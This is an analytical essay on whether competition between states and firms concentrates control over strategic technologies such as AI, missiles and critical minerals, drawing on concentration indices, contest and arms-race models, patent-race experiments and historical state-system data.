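# Does competition concentrate control over strategic technologies?

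## What counts as concentrated control

Competing states and companies tend to build up the technologies that they expect to decide the contest. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built missiles and spy satellites. Today American and Chinese companies, often with their governments' encouragement, build data centres and train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many writers on AI conclude that rivalry also leaves control over such technologies in fewer hands. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race for AI leadership, argues that geopolitical competition pushes governments towards centralising AI and justifying consolidation as "security". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, presents a stronger version, in which advantages in AI compound until they eliminate competition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence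 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could replace the present anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy.

The claim that competition concentrates control needs evidence that competitors accumulate capability and separate evidence that control ends up in fewer hands. Specialists already treat the race and the concentration as different dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds. "Competitive dynamics" (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, and "power centralization" scored 3.47. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at about 17% for the race and 18% for centralisation.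 When they assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions, those figures fell to 7% and 11%. These are opinions with wide margins, and nobody asked the panel whether the race causes the centralisation. Still, the experts seem to think that governments and companies could calm the race and leave much of the concentration in place.

### Accumulation and concentration

Accumulation is growth in the total amount of a capability that competitors hold, whatever their shares. Concentration is a rise in the share of the largest holders, or a fall in the number of holders. A holder is a state, firm or office that can decide on its own to use the technology. The hypothetical missile stockpiles below show how much accumulation and concentration can differ.

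| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 70 | 400 |
| State B | 20 | 300 |
| State C | 10 | 200 |
| State D | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **100** | **1,000** |
| Number of holders | 3 | 4 |
| Share of the largest holder | 70% | 40% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 5,400 | 3,000 |

The total number of missiles rises tenfold, but State A's share falls from 70% to 40% and a fourth state acquires them. Measured by share, A becomes less dominant. Its arsenal alone would suggest the opposite, because it grows almost sixfold and A's lead over State B doubles from 50 missiles to 100.

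The rest of the argument relies on the measures in the last three rows: the number of holders, the largest holder's share, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The largest holder's share is its stock divided by the total, here 400 out of 1,000. One can also add up the shares of the top two or top five holders. The HHI is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders. For the later column, that is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. If one holder had everything, the HHI would be 10,000.

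Competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American agencies generally regard a market scoring between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These thresholds have no special meaning for missiles. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes a more widely applicable reading from the older economic literature, dividing 10,000 by the index to get the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score. By this measure, State A's world goes from 1.9 equal-sized holders to 3.3.

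No single measure is enough. Counting holders gives large and small ones the same weight. Adding up the shares of the top holders requires an arbitrary choice of how many to include, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) points out, and that choice can change the conclusion. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the top tenth of 740 companies in AI computing and hardware account for about 86% of the measured business ties, a share that suggests an oligopoly even though the group contains 74 companies. The HHI for the same network is only 540 on the 10,000-point scale, equivalent to about 18 equal companies. The paper calls the network highly concentrated, which is hard to accept on the HHI alone.

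### Possession, access and veto

Shares also don't show what a holder can do. For example, the owner of a delivery van has possession. An employee with a key has access, because she can use the van until the owner asks for the key back. A neighbour who controls the only gate to the yard has a veto, because he can keep the van from leaving even if he owns no van and can't drive.

Strategic technologies divide in the same way. An army that subscribes to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has access without possession. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that can enforce rules on their own use, describes a more durable kind of access. A leading state's developer could place its AI model on these chips in another country. That country could then use the model privately but not inspect it, and its access could not be revoked. The chips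 could also block a large training run from starting unless several states approved it. Each of those states would then have a veto, even if one of them owned nearly all the chips.

Because of how they are defined, measures based on shares almost always miss vetoes. Suppose two shareholders own 66% and 34% of a company whose rules require a two-thirds majority. Each can veto the other's proposals, so they have equal scores on the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a participant's vote turns a losing side into a winning one. Abeltino and colleagues review a family of such indices alongside the HHI, and warn that the classical versions suit single, isolated votes but work poorly for complex ownership networks.

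Control of a very cheap input can also give a country a veto. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives an HHI of 9,804 by Akimitsu's calculation. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely matter to the buyer, but losing the supply would matter a great deal. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium production is therefore a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain whose holder can cut others off.

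### Four places to look

Control can concentrate among states, among firms, between a state and its own firms, or inside a single organisation. Control over the same technology can become more concentrated at one of these levels while becoming less concentrated at another.

For example, Akimitsu counted releases of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, by developer and found an HHI of about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some twenty equal firms. When releases are counted by the developers' home countries, the HHI was already near 2,977 in 2023 and had risen to roughly 5,539 by 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models up to July, and the method gives every model the same weight regardless of capability, but the gap between the developer and country figures is too large for either weakness to account for. In 2025, the last full year,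 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68.

Which of the two figures describes *control* depends on what governments can make their companies do. There are roughly two holders of control if the US and Chinese governments can each direct every developer in their country, and many more if they cannot. How to interpret the other numbers also depends on this power of states over firms, which market shares do not measure.

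These figures also don't measure changes inside an organisation. Stead and Hobbs observe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company leaders have needed boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could let a leader do without such people. The country's share of the technology would stay the same while fewer people had a say in its use, much as one president can control a large nuclear stockpile.

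Stead and Hobbs define power more broadly than control over a technology, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. They consider power extremely concentrated only if AI helps a few actors acquire it, those actors use it to disempower most people, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse. A country could have a single supplier of a vital technology without meeting either of the last two conditions.

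### What makes a technology strategic

Some important technologies need no special attention from the state. To identify those that do, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) proposes a test that multiplies three factors: importance, externality and nationalization. Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that decision-makers do not take into account because it falls on others. Nationalization is the degree to which that benefit or harm falls on one nation and not on its rivals; the term does not refer to state takeovers here.

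Because the factors multiply, a technology that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. Infantry need machine guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so they are important but not strategic. A brewing method that improves with practice may shut out newcomers, but it hardly affects national power. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, would be very hard to copy, but its gains will spread to all the participants.

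Ding and Dafoe then describe three ways in which a technology can pass the test:

- **Cumulative:** experience, scale or an early start raises barriers against newcomers. China's makers of aircraft engines still trailed the leaders when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite government support.
- **Infrastructure:** the benefits spread so widely that no single firm or military service will invest enough. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected incoming British bombers and no fighters went up to meet them.
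- **Dependency:** there are few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary can cut off the supply. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and the British blockade kept them from Germany's explosives factories.

One technology can belong under all of these headings, as oil does, and the considerations can conflict. When Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, the change would give the whole fleet more speed and range but make it rely on distant imports. Ding and Dafoe think that the infrastructure logic is the most central for AI and that the dependency logic has received disproportionate attention.

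Under their theory's dependency logic, a technology counts as strategic partly because it has few suppliers, so finding that few parties control such technologies would not show that rivalry concentrates control. The cumulative logic has a milder form of this problem, since barriers to entry limit the number of holders whether or not anyone feels threatened. Those barriers can wear away. By the 1980s steelmaking had become standardised enough to spread easily, while experience building the previous generation was still an advantage in supercomputers. Railways, electricity and radar are fairer tests because the infrastructure logic does not require a technology to have few holders.

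### The security dilemma

States that want only to be left alone may still build up arms. Jervis (1978) gave the standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, whatever its intentions, and the others respond. Britain, an island that depended on trade, needed a navy strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open, but such a navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or commerce of its own.

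Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both would have spent a lot of money. The memorandum favoured building, but Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build.

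Two railways that cancel each other out are an example of accumulation without concentration. In Jervis's account, whether a security dilemma concentrates control depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Where attack is easier, wars tend to be short and decisive, so states must find allies in peacetime, which makes a division into two camps more likely. Rulers also find it attractive to conquer neighbours and subdue rivals at home, as kings once did with feudal barons. Where defence is easier, small states can hold off large ones, and states "approach equality in what they can do to each other". A security dilemma can therefore reduce the number of independent powers or help to preserve many of them.

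Rendall and colleagues think AI creates the dangerous kind of security dilemma, because everyone has a reason to hurry if the first to reach superintelligence might dominate the rest. They note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat attempts to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, even by a superintelligence, and that others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If these dissenters are right, the race may end more like the two railways did.

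### What would show that competition is the cause

Some contested technologies have few holders, but showing that competition *systematically* concentrates control requires comparing them with cases where competition is weak. The comparison could be between the same technology in a tense decade and a calm one, or between similar technologies with and without a serious rival in view. If there are just as few holders when competition is weak, rivalry is probably not the reason. Three other causes could also keep the number of holders small.

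High fixed costs are the most obvious cause of concentration. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the price of chips, data centres and electricity favours companies that can finance them internally or reserve capacity years ahead. Computing power then leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power. This loop can operate without a hostile foreign state, but competition can still add to the concentration, since rivals trying to outspend one another can drive up the cost of competing.

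Holders may also agree to restrict supply. In 1986 the United States negotiated limits on machine-tool exports from Japan and other countries, mainly out of concern for its defence industry. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain had begun to loosen Japan's hold on parts of the market, and Ding and Dafoe report that the agreement held them back. Rivalry motivated the agreement, but the negotiated limits kept supply concentrated. A further question is whether new suppliers multiply when such an agreement lapses.

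The effect of domestic politics is harder to isolate. Jervis notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make arms attractive in themselves, so a state may keep building them with little regard for its enemies. Rulers may also centralise control because they fear a coup rather than an invasion. Domestic politics can also keep control divided, as it did between the German navy and air force.

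Akimitsu tested whether China's dominance of many critical minerals reflects where the ores lie by computing the HHI for reserves, production and refining. For every mineral with reported reserves, concentration was lowest for reserves and highest for refining, so geology cannot be the main explanation. The comparison does not show whether the refineries gathered in one country because of strategic rivalry, economies of scale or Chinese domestic policy.

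## Economic and arms race models of rivalry

Data on who holds a technology rarely show why so few hold it. Formal models can help because the modeller sets the rivals' goals, their costs and whether newcomers can enter, and can then change one assumption at a time. The models below suggest that rivalry alone does little to concentrate control. When control does end up in few hands, the cause is usually something added to the rivalry, such as a cost advantage or a prize that the rivals cannot share. Models can't show how often real rivalries meet the models' assumptions.

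### Contests for a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model of rivals who spend money to win something of fixed value. Each rival's share of a prize worth V equals its share of total spending, so a rival who spends x out of a total of X receives V·x/X. Spending one more unit increases the rival's winnings by V(X − x)/X², so the rival stops when that gain falls to 1. With n identical rivals, X equals nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value.

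If the prize is worth 100, two rivals spend 50 between them, three spend about 67 and ten spend 90. Adding rivals therefore increases accumulation but reduces concentration, since each holds a share of 1/n. The HHI falls from 5,000 with two rivals to 1,000 with ten. Economists call the total cost of a contest relative to its prize "rent dissipation". *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) describes the "Tullock paradox", the long-standing puzzle that rivals spend far less than the prize is worth.

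Real rivals are seldom identical. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contests between two players who differ in strength, in how much they value the prize, and in bargaining power. To model a difference in strength, let the first rival pay c1 for each unit of effort and the second pay c2. The first stops adding effort when V·x2/X² = c1, and the second when V·x1/X² = c2. Dividing one equation by the other gives x1/x2 = c2/c1, so the ratio of their efforts reflects the cost advantage without enlarging it. The first rival's share is c2/(c1 + c2). If missiles cost the second state twice as much as the first, the first gets two-thirds of them. If costs are equal but one state values the prize twice as highly as its rival, that state also gets two-thirds.

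Adding a third rival can drive out the weakest holder and still slightly reduce concentration. With n active rivals, each one's share is 1 − (n − 1)c/C, where c is its unit cost and C is the sum of all the rivals' unit costs. The two states with unit costs of 1 and 2 hold 67% and 33%. If another state with a unit cost of 1 joins them, the weaker state's share becomes 1 − (2 × 2)/4, which is zero, so it gives up and the two stronger states hold half each. There are still two holders, but the HHI falls from 5,556 to 5,000.

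So far the rivals have been able to divide the prize, as they might divide customers or territory. The same equations apply when only one rival can win the prize, if x/X is the chance of winning. Ten equal rivals would still spend 90, but the winner would hold everything, so the HHI would be 10,000. The decisive lead in superintelligence that worries Rendall and colleagues would be a prize of this kind. An observer could not tell from heavy spending by ten well-matched competitors whether they would divide the prize or one would take it all.

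### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered modern weather forecasting, wrote a model with no prize at all. His states arm because their rivals arm. Each state's arsenal grows in response to the other's and because of a constant that stands for grievance or ambition, while the burden of its own arsenal holds it back. In a simple case, with x and y as the two arsenals:

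- rate of change of x = y − 2x + 10
- rate of change of y = x − 2y + 10

The build-up stops when both rates are zero, which means 2x = y + 10 and 2y = x + 10. Each state then has 10 units, for a total of 20.

If the first state becomes more ambitious and its constant rises from 10 to 20, the first equation becomes 2x = y + 20. Since y = (x + 10)/2, this reduces to 1.5x = 25, so x is 16.7 and y is 13.3. The total rises by half, to 30, but the shares move only to 56% and 44%, and the HHI rises only from 5,000 to 5,062.

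The shares stay close because the second state reacts. If neither state reacted to the other, the equations would be 2x = 20 and 2y = 10, and the more ambitious state would have 10 units to its rival's 5, or 67% of the total. In this example, rivalry doubles the total number of weapons and makes the two sides more equal.

Stronger reactions level the two arsenals even more. If each state responds to the other's arsenal three times as strongly, the first equation becomes 3y − 2x + 20 and the second becomes 3x − 2y + 10. The build-up never stops, because the total now grows faster the larger it gets. But subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at a rate of 10 minus five times its size, so it settles at 2 units. As both arsenals keep growing, that gap becomes a negligible difference in share.

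No state can keep this up, and limited budgets change the result. Suppose the second state can't afford more than 12 units. In the runaway race, the first state would settle at 28 units and hold 70% of the total. In the milder race, the same ceiling would leave the first state with only 57%. A fierce arms race can therefore concentrate weapons in the richer state, but in this model only if the poorer one runs out of money first. Richardson's equations also leave out conquest, alliances and new entrants, any of which could matter more than the size of the arsenals.

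### Sunk costs and the number of competitors

Both of these models start with a fixed list of possible rivals. The economist John Sutton asked what determines how many competitors a market can support, and his answer comes closest to a general reason why competition might keep control concentrated.

Sutton's starting point resembles Tullock's contest with an entry fee. Each of n equal rivals receives V/n and spends V(n − 1)/n², which leaves it V/n². If taking part costs F, newcomers enter until V/n² falls to F. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out Sutton's version for an ordinary market. Firms sell identical goods to customers who spend a total of S whatever the price. Each firm pays a sunk cost F, which it can't recover if it leaves, and then decides how much to produce. With N firms, the profit margin is 1/N of the price and each firm's sales are S/N, so its profit before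 the sunk cost is S/N². Entry stops when S/N² = F, which gives N = √(S/F).

If the fixed cost F is 100, a market of 2,500 supports five firms and a market of 250,000 supports fifty. High fixed costs limit the number of firms, but that number gradually rises as the market grows.

This changes when firms can spend money to make their products better than their rivals'. Sunk spending that competitors choose to raise in order to outdo each other is an *endogenous sunk cost*. Research and advertising are the usual examples. The number of firms now follows from five steps:

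1. One firm raises its quality to v times that of everyone else. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality for the price. The firm's share of their spending becomes s = 1 − 1/(v + 1/(N − 1)), which is 1/N when v = 1.
2. The firm's profit margin is equal to its share, so its profit before fixed costs is S × s².
3. Starting from equal quality, a 1% improvement raises the firm's share by (N − 1)²/N per cent. Profit depends on the square of the share, so it rises by twice as much, or 2(N + 1/N − 2) per cent.
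4. The same improvement raises the firm's fixed cost by b per cent. The number b is the elasticity of fixed cost with respect to quality.
5. Because newcomers can enter freely, profit before fixed costs ends up equal to the fixed cost. One per cent of each is then the same amount of money, and a firm stops improving its product when the two percentages match. Therefore N + 1/N − 2 = b/2.

The size of the market no longer appears in the equation. If b is 2, the market supports 2.6 firms, so in practice two or three. If b is 4, it supports 3.7, and if b is 8, it supports 5.8. The market supports fewer firms when quality is cheap to improve, because each firm then has more reason to try to outspend the rest.

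When b = 2 and the market again grows from 2,500 to 250,000, the number of firms stays at 2.6 and their market shares don't change, while each firm's fixed cost rises a hundredfold, from about 365 to about 36,500. If fixed costs had stayed constant, concentration would have fallen as the market grew. Competition in this example prevents that fall but doesn't increase concentration.

Concentration can also rise, though not by much in the standard examples. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a numerical example in which firms begin to compete on quality once the market reaches a size of 1,000. The number of firms grows with the market up to that point, then slowly declines from a little over three towards 2.6 as the market grows further. Ford and Stern also find that customers gain despite the higher prices, because quality improves faster than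 prices rise. This finding may be less reassuring for weapons than for products such as broadband.

The escalation depends on how much firms gain from extra spending. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) presents a simpler model, by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which prices are fixed and firms compete by advertising. A firm that spends A gets a share of the market equal to A^g divided by the sum of A^g for all firms. This is Tullock's rule when g is 1. When g is above 1, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets more than twice the rival's share.

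As the market grows, the number of firms in this model approaches g/(g − 1). This limit is eleven firms when g is 1.1, three when it is 1.5 and two when it is 2. When g is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit. So a small change in the rewards for outspending a rival can determine whether the number of firms keeps rising with the market or levels off. For most strategic technologies, nobody has a good estimate of g.

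An improvement must also win customers from the whole market. Sheldon explains that in Sutton's later work, firms can pursue separate lines of research for separate groups of buyers. If progress on one line does little to attract the buyers of another, many firms can survive even though all spend heavily on research. Spending on AI data centres could be the kind of escalation Sutton describes if the resulting models attract buyers from many of these groups at once.

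Sheldon applies the theory to genetically modified crops. After 1998, six companies accounted for over 80% of the crop trials for release in the United States. American biotechnology companies spent an average of 71.4% of their sales revenue on research between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% in drugs and medicines. Both figures fit the theory, but Sheldon admits that the match rests on "casual empiricism". The first wave of takeovers had a different cause. Producing a modified crop required genes, a method of inserting them and high-quality seed lines, and large companies bought the owners of these assets to avoid the trouble of licensing them.

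Sutton's own, broader evidence comes from *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which compared twenty food and drink markets across six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated than small ones if firms advertised little, but even large markets stayed fairly concentrated if firms advertised heavily. This supports the mechanism for soup and soft drinks, where advertising takes the place of research.

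Sunk costs can also preserve competitors. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* compared 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were larger relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is probably because a company that can't resell its plant gains little by closing it. A state that has already paid for its missile force is in much the same position.

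### Races over time

Competitors in Sutton's model start as equals and settle into a lasting equilibrium. In a race, one side's lead affects how hard each side tries later. Economists have mostly studied this effect in patent races, in which the first firm to complete an invention gets the exclusive right to it.

A very small lead can end a patent race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) identifies conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out. For example, suppose that a patent is worth 100, that each step towards it costs 10 and takes at least a month, and that the leader needs five more steps while the follower needs six. The follower's six steps would cost 60, which is less than the patent is worth. But if it tried, the leader would hurry and finish a month earlier, and the follower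 would have spent its money for nothing. The follower therefore drops out, and the leader can take its time and still win the monopoly.

In this case, accumulation slows as concentration increases. Once the follower gives up, the leader no longer has to hurry and total spending falls, so a lull in a race may mean that one side has already won.

The result depends on whether the follower can *leapfrog*, or overtake the leader without first catching up step by step. Suppose the follower can spend 15 on an untested design that has a one-in-five chance of winning the patent outright. The gamble is worth 20 on average, so the follower stays in the race and the leader can't slow down. Fudenberg and colleagues show that whether a tiny head start is enough to preempt a rival depends on whether leapfrogging is possible.

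Most races are less abrupt. If the leader's advantage tends to grow over time, the pattern is called *increasing dominance*. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) examines two firms whose efforts gradually shift the balance between them, and finds that the balance tends to move towards the position where their combined payoff is greater. Other effects also influence the outcome, but this one is easy to illustrate with numbers.

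Suppose two firms earn 3 each when they are level, but if one pulls far ahead, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. A firm that is slightly ahead has 5 at stake, the difference between pulling far ahead and being caught. The firm behind has 2 at stake, so the leader works harder and the gap tends to grow. Suppose instead that level firms earn 5 each, and a firm that is far ahead earns 7 while the other earns 1. The leader now has 2 at stake and the follower has 4, so the gap tends to close. In each case, the difference between the two stakes equals the difference between the firms' combined payoffs when one is far ahead and when they are level, which are 9 and 6 in the first case and 8 and 10 in the second.

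Companies often resemble the first case, because evenly matched competitors cut their prices and a monopolist doesn't have to. It is less clear which case describes hostile states. If a state would lose much more by being dominated than it would gain by dominating, the laggard has more at stake and should try harder. These numbers also rest on the assumption that the same effort produces equal progress for both sides, which would no longer hold if, for example, the leader used its AI to speed up its AI research.

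Several later models also favour the leader. In *Technology Ladders and R&D in Dynamic Cournot Markets*, firms choose their output and research spending over time, and market leaders tend to invest more in research. But in the same model, the hope of a future monopoly can lead a firm to invest even when it is too far behind to produce anything yet.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that a lead can grow even if the combined payoff never changes and both sides have identical, fixed budgets. The two competitors choose only which line of research to follow. In Cabral's example, two laboratories each pick a ceramic to try to make a better superconductor. If both pick the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The leader prefers this because it has more to lose from being caught than to gain from moving further ahead. The laggard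 needs the gap to change, so it tends to pick the other ceramic even if that one is a little less promising, in which case it falls further behind on average.

The drift may be slow. Suppose the better line succeeds 52% of the time and the worse one 48%, and that the leader picks the better line in 60% of rounds and the laggard in 40%. The lead would then grow by one step every 125 rounds on average. Cabral proves the result for two competitors and nearly equally promising lines of research. If one line is much better, both competitors choose it and the gap stops changing. Cabral compares the two-player case to a sailing match, in which the leading boat covers its rival's every move, and suspects that a race with three or more boats is more complicated.

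Other models produce regular changes of leader. Harrington, Iskhakov and colleagues (2010) model two firms that compete on price and can buy new technology to cut their costs. In the model, firms invest to "leap frog" each other and become the cheaper producer, at least for a while. They do this even though they would bid the price down to cost and earn nothing if both bought the latest technology at the same time.

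Leapfrogging of this kind makes concentration hard to measure. When two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one can serve every buyer, it takes the whole market. The market would therefore be a monopoly in any given year, with an HHI of 10,000, but over several decades each firm might hold it about half the time. Whether that counts as concentrated control depends on what the leader can do while it is ahead. A soap manufacturer can only sell soap, but a state might use a temporary military lead to prevent its rivals from ever catching up.

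### Concentration by chance

Random growth alone can concentrate a market, making shares very unequal even when no competitor has an advantage or reacts to the others. Robert Gibrat, a French engineer, proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on its size.

Suppose four states each start with 100 units of some capability, and in every period each state's stock either doubles or halves with equal probability. The table shows a case in which the states' results match the probabilities exactly.

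| | Start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| State B | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| State C | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| State D | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| **Total** | **400** | **500** | **625** |
| Share of the largest holder | 25% | 40% | 64% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 2,500 | 3,400 | 4,624 |

After two periods, State A holds 64% of the total because it was lucky twice, though an observer might credit a better strategy or blame the rivalry. Milder luck also produces concentration, but more slowly. If yearly growth rates vary by around 20 percentage points among many firms that start out equal, the top tenth will hold about 39% of the total after 25 years and about 76% after a century.

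Gibrat's process has no natural end, so if real shares settle down, something must be working against it. New competitors may enter, or small holders may grow faster than large ones. A rise in the leader's share isn't enough to show increasing dominance, because luck alone would produce one. Historical evidence has to show that leaders grow faster than followers *on average*, or that shares diverge more in periods of intense rivalry than in calm ones.

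### Laboratory contests and patent races

Economists have tested several of these models on volunteers, most of them university students. In a typical version of Tullock's contest, each player receives some money and can spend it on lottery tickets, and a draw decides who gets the prize. Two players competing for a prize of 100 should spend 25 each.

People usually spend much more than Tullock's formula predicts. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review of 30 contest experiments found significant overspending in 28 of them, with a median of 72% above the theoretical prediction. At that rate, two players would spend 86 between them on a prize of 100, and four players would spend 129, more than the prize is worth. The formula may therefore understate how much rivals accumulate, at least when the rivals are people in a laboratory. Players also differ widely in how much they spend, although the theory predicts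 that identical players will spend the same amount, so some inequality in shares seems to come from temperament.

Patent race experiments test more directly whether leaders pull away. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) reports an experiment based on Harris and Vickers's model of a race with several stages. In the model, the leader invests more than the follower, and the race turns into a monopoly as the gap widens. In the experiment, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a wider gap didn't bring the race closer to monopoly. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race progressed.

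Later experiments give more support to the idea of increasing dominance. In *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo studied races with no fixed end and a series of prizes. In theory, small changes to the rules should have determined whether competition continued or one player became entrenched as leader. The players responded to these changes much less than predicted, and most versions of the race tended towards an entrenched leader.

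In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players randomly and anonymously for each race and gave them full information about their rival's position. They varied who started ahead and how far the players were from the target. Average effort was highest when the players were tied, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players who started behind were less likely to win. Part of each player's research could also spill over to the other, and players invested more after a round in which this had happened.

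The newer results point to discouragement as the cause. In Kassab and Xie's races, leaders made less effort than tied players, and followers made even less. This is a milder version of the preemption model, in which the follower drops out altogether. It also suggests that accumulation is greatest when the race is close, and that spending falls as one side pulls ahead.

This result may not apply to governments. A student who falls behind loses a few dollars, so giving up is easy. A state that falls behind a hostile neighbour may fear for its independence, and the example with a desperate laggard suggests that it could try harder than the leader. A laboratory session also lasts an hour or two, while a rivalry between states can outlast several governments, each with its own generals and voters to satisfy. Experimenters set the number of participants and don't allow mergers, alliances or new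 entrants, so these experiments can't test Sutton's prediction about how many competitors survive.

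## Long-run records of rival states and new weapons

States have conquered, joined and copied one another over thousands of years, a history that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. This history can show whether long rivalry leaves fewer independent states and whether a new weapon stays with the state that first built it. The evidence on both questions is more mixed than the usual theories suggest.

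### The balance of power

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that lasting domination by one state is almost impossible. Under international anarchy, states that want to survive react when one of them grows too strong. They copy its weapons and methods, which Waltz called internal balancing, and form alliances against it, which he called external balancing. If this is right, rivalry leads states to accumulate plenty of weapons, but any concentration of control soon reverses.

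Like Waltz, John Mearsheimer starts from anarchy, but he expects states to want more power. A state can never be sure how much power will keep it safe, so great powers seek as much as they can get and try to dominate their own region. Mearsheimer does not expect most of them to succeed, because their neighbours resist and armies have trouble crossing seas. But distant states would rather leave the fighting to those neighbours, so his theory allows more room for domination than Waltz's.

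Both theories grew out of European history, so Europe is a poor place to test whether they hold everywhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore assembled eight case studies from earlier periods and other continents, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, and the Americas before 1800. They counted a group of states as a system if each had to take the others' behaviour into account. They classed a system as hierarchical if one power dominated most of it politically and militarily, even when some neighbours stayed free, as the Parthians did on Rome's eastern border.

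Domination was the usual outcome in these cases, but eight selected cases can't show how common it is in general, so the editors also used a larger dataset. The book surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years and finds balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common, according to *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019). Most systems drifted towards a single dominant power, sometimes for centuries. Europe was exceptional because no one power ever dominated it for long. The editors and their contributors also published the test as an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

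An even split counts against Waltz's theory, which he thought valid for all the centuries we can contemplate. It only modestly supports the opposite claim, that rivalry systematically concentrates control. The survey also counts a system with two great powers as balanced, although its HHI could be around 5,000. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, reviews four books and concludes that the strong versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version, in which states react to one another's power without necessarily producing a balance, might be consistent with it.

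Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why balancing fails. An alliance against a rising power benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. States also disagree about which power is the threat. One may side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor, and realize too late that it helped the future conqueror. Imitating a stronger rival is also difficult, because reforms that strengthen a state usually take something away from powerful people inside it.

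New states can counteract concentration, much as new firms do in a market. An expanding empire puts pressure on peoples outside the existing system, which gives them a reason to organise as states. Russia and later the United States entered the modern European system from its edges and helped to stop would-be conquerors at its centre. A system that already included every region would lose this source of new holders of strategic technologies.

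### War and the number of European states

The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that even Europe, the standard example of balance, went from about 200 states in 1500 to as few as 25 in 1918. He also gave the best-known explanation for the decline. *War making and state making as organized crime* describes national states as organisations that more or less successfully claim control over the main means of violence in a large territory. War pushed rulers to build such organisations. As armies grew more expensive, rulers had to collect more taxes, which required officials who answered to them and not to local lords. States that managed this conquered those that did not, and used the new territory to pay for the next war. Tilly also distinguished accumulation from concentration, writing that "coercive means, like capital, can both accumulate and concentrate."

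*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) replaced that rough estimate with maps of every European state from 1100 to 1790. Between 1400 and 1790 the average state grew from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres. A few very large states raised that average, while the median state shrank from roughly 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than Malta. Small states also tended to last longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th.

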